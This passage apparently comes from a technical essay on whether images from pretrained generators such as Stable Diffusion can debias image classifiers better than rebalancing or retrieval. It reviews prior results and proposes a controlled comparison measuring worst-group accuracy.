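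The result doesn't transfer directly to debiasing, because Geng and colleagues measured accuracy and left robustness and fairness to future work. Retrieval can also find too few images. A search of all two billion captions found only 139,000 usable aircraft images, and some combinations of object and background will be much rarer. Geng and colleagues suggest that generators may be most valuable for combinations that are rare or absent in the pretraining data, which is close to the purpose of debiasing. Retrieval is also impossible when the pretraining data is private. In an earlier medical experiment that they cite, images from a Stable Diffusion model adapted to real medical images trained a better classifier than medical images retrieved from LAION.

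Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison using worst-group accuracy. Later work on generated training images has had mixed results. In the tests by Adamkiewicz and colleagues, no generator beat the 45.5% accuracy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model behind SAGE. Stable Diffusion 3.5 gave 38.9% in its medium size, 28.2% in its large size and 15.0% in a faster "turbo" version. Replacing SAGE's generator with a newer one might therefore make the results worse, although adapting the new generator to the task could change that.

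*SynGallery* (2026) reports that synthetic images worked better than real ones for training a model to recognise individual artworks. The synthetic images show real paintings from many viewpoints in a simulated gallery. With the number of training images fixed at 12,403, replacing all the catalogue photographs with these views raised a precision score from 67.18 to 73.47. A model trained on 24,490 views and no ordinary photographs beat one trained on 397,000 real images on two of the three measures. The paintings came from the catalogue photographs, and the simulation varied only how a visitor would see them. Synthetic images can evidently beat real ones when they keep the content accurate and vary the irrelevant features in a known way, but this simulation controlled both much more tightly than Stable Diffusion does when it generates a bird in a forest.

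### A comparison that would settle the question

The test proposed earlier for VQ-VAE-2 would need some changes for a pretrained generator, whose pretraining data would have to be open to search. The same classifier would train on the biased photographs with one of these additions:

| Addition | Outside images used |
|---|---|
| none, with the real groups rebalanced | none by the method |
| images from a generator trained only on the biased photographs | none by the method |
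| images from the pretrained generator, adapted to the biased photographs, with the original bias | the pretraining data |
| images from the same adapted generator, with label and nuisance independent | the pretraining data |
| real photographs retrieved from the pretraining data for the rare groups | the pretraining data |

Every version should use the same group labels, number of added images and amount of tuning. Each should also use the full DFR procedure, with repeated draws and the penalty, on the same kind of refitting set, because the CelebA results show how much simplifying the procedure can distort the outcome. The experimenter would run the whole comparison once with a pretrained classifier and once with one trained from random weights, because pretrained weights also bring in outside data.

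The test photographs must not be in the generator's training data. Waterbirds and CelebA are built from pictures that have long been available online, so Stable Diffusion may have trained on some of them. Removing a picture's influence from a trained generator is not as easy as removing duplicates from a retrieved set. Testing on photographs taken after the generator's training ended would avoid the problem.

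If the adapted generator led to higher worst-group accuracy on real photographs than both rebalancing and retrieval, generation would have added something that neither the biased photographs nor the outside ones could provide directly. If it beat rebalancing but not retrieval, the improvement would be due to the outside data, and the generator would be useful mainly when that data is private or too large to search. If it beat rebalancing when each rare group had 10 photographs or none, but not when each had 50, engineers could reserve it for groups that are almost or completely empty.
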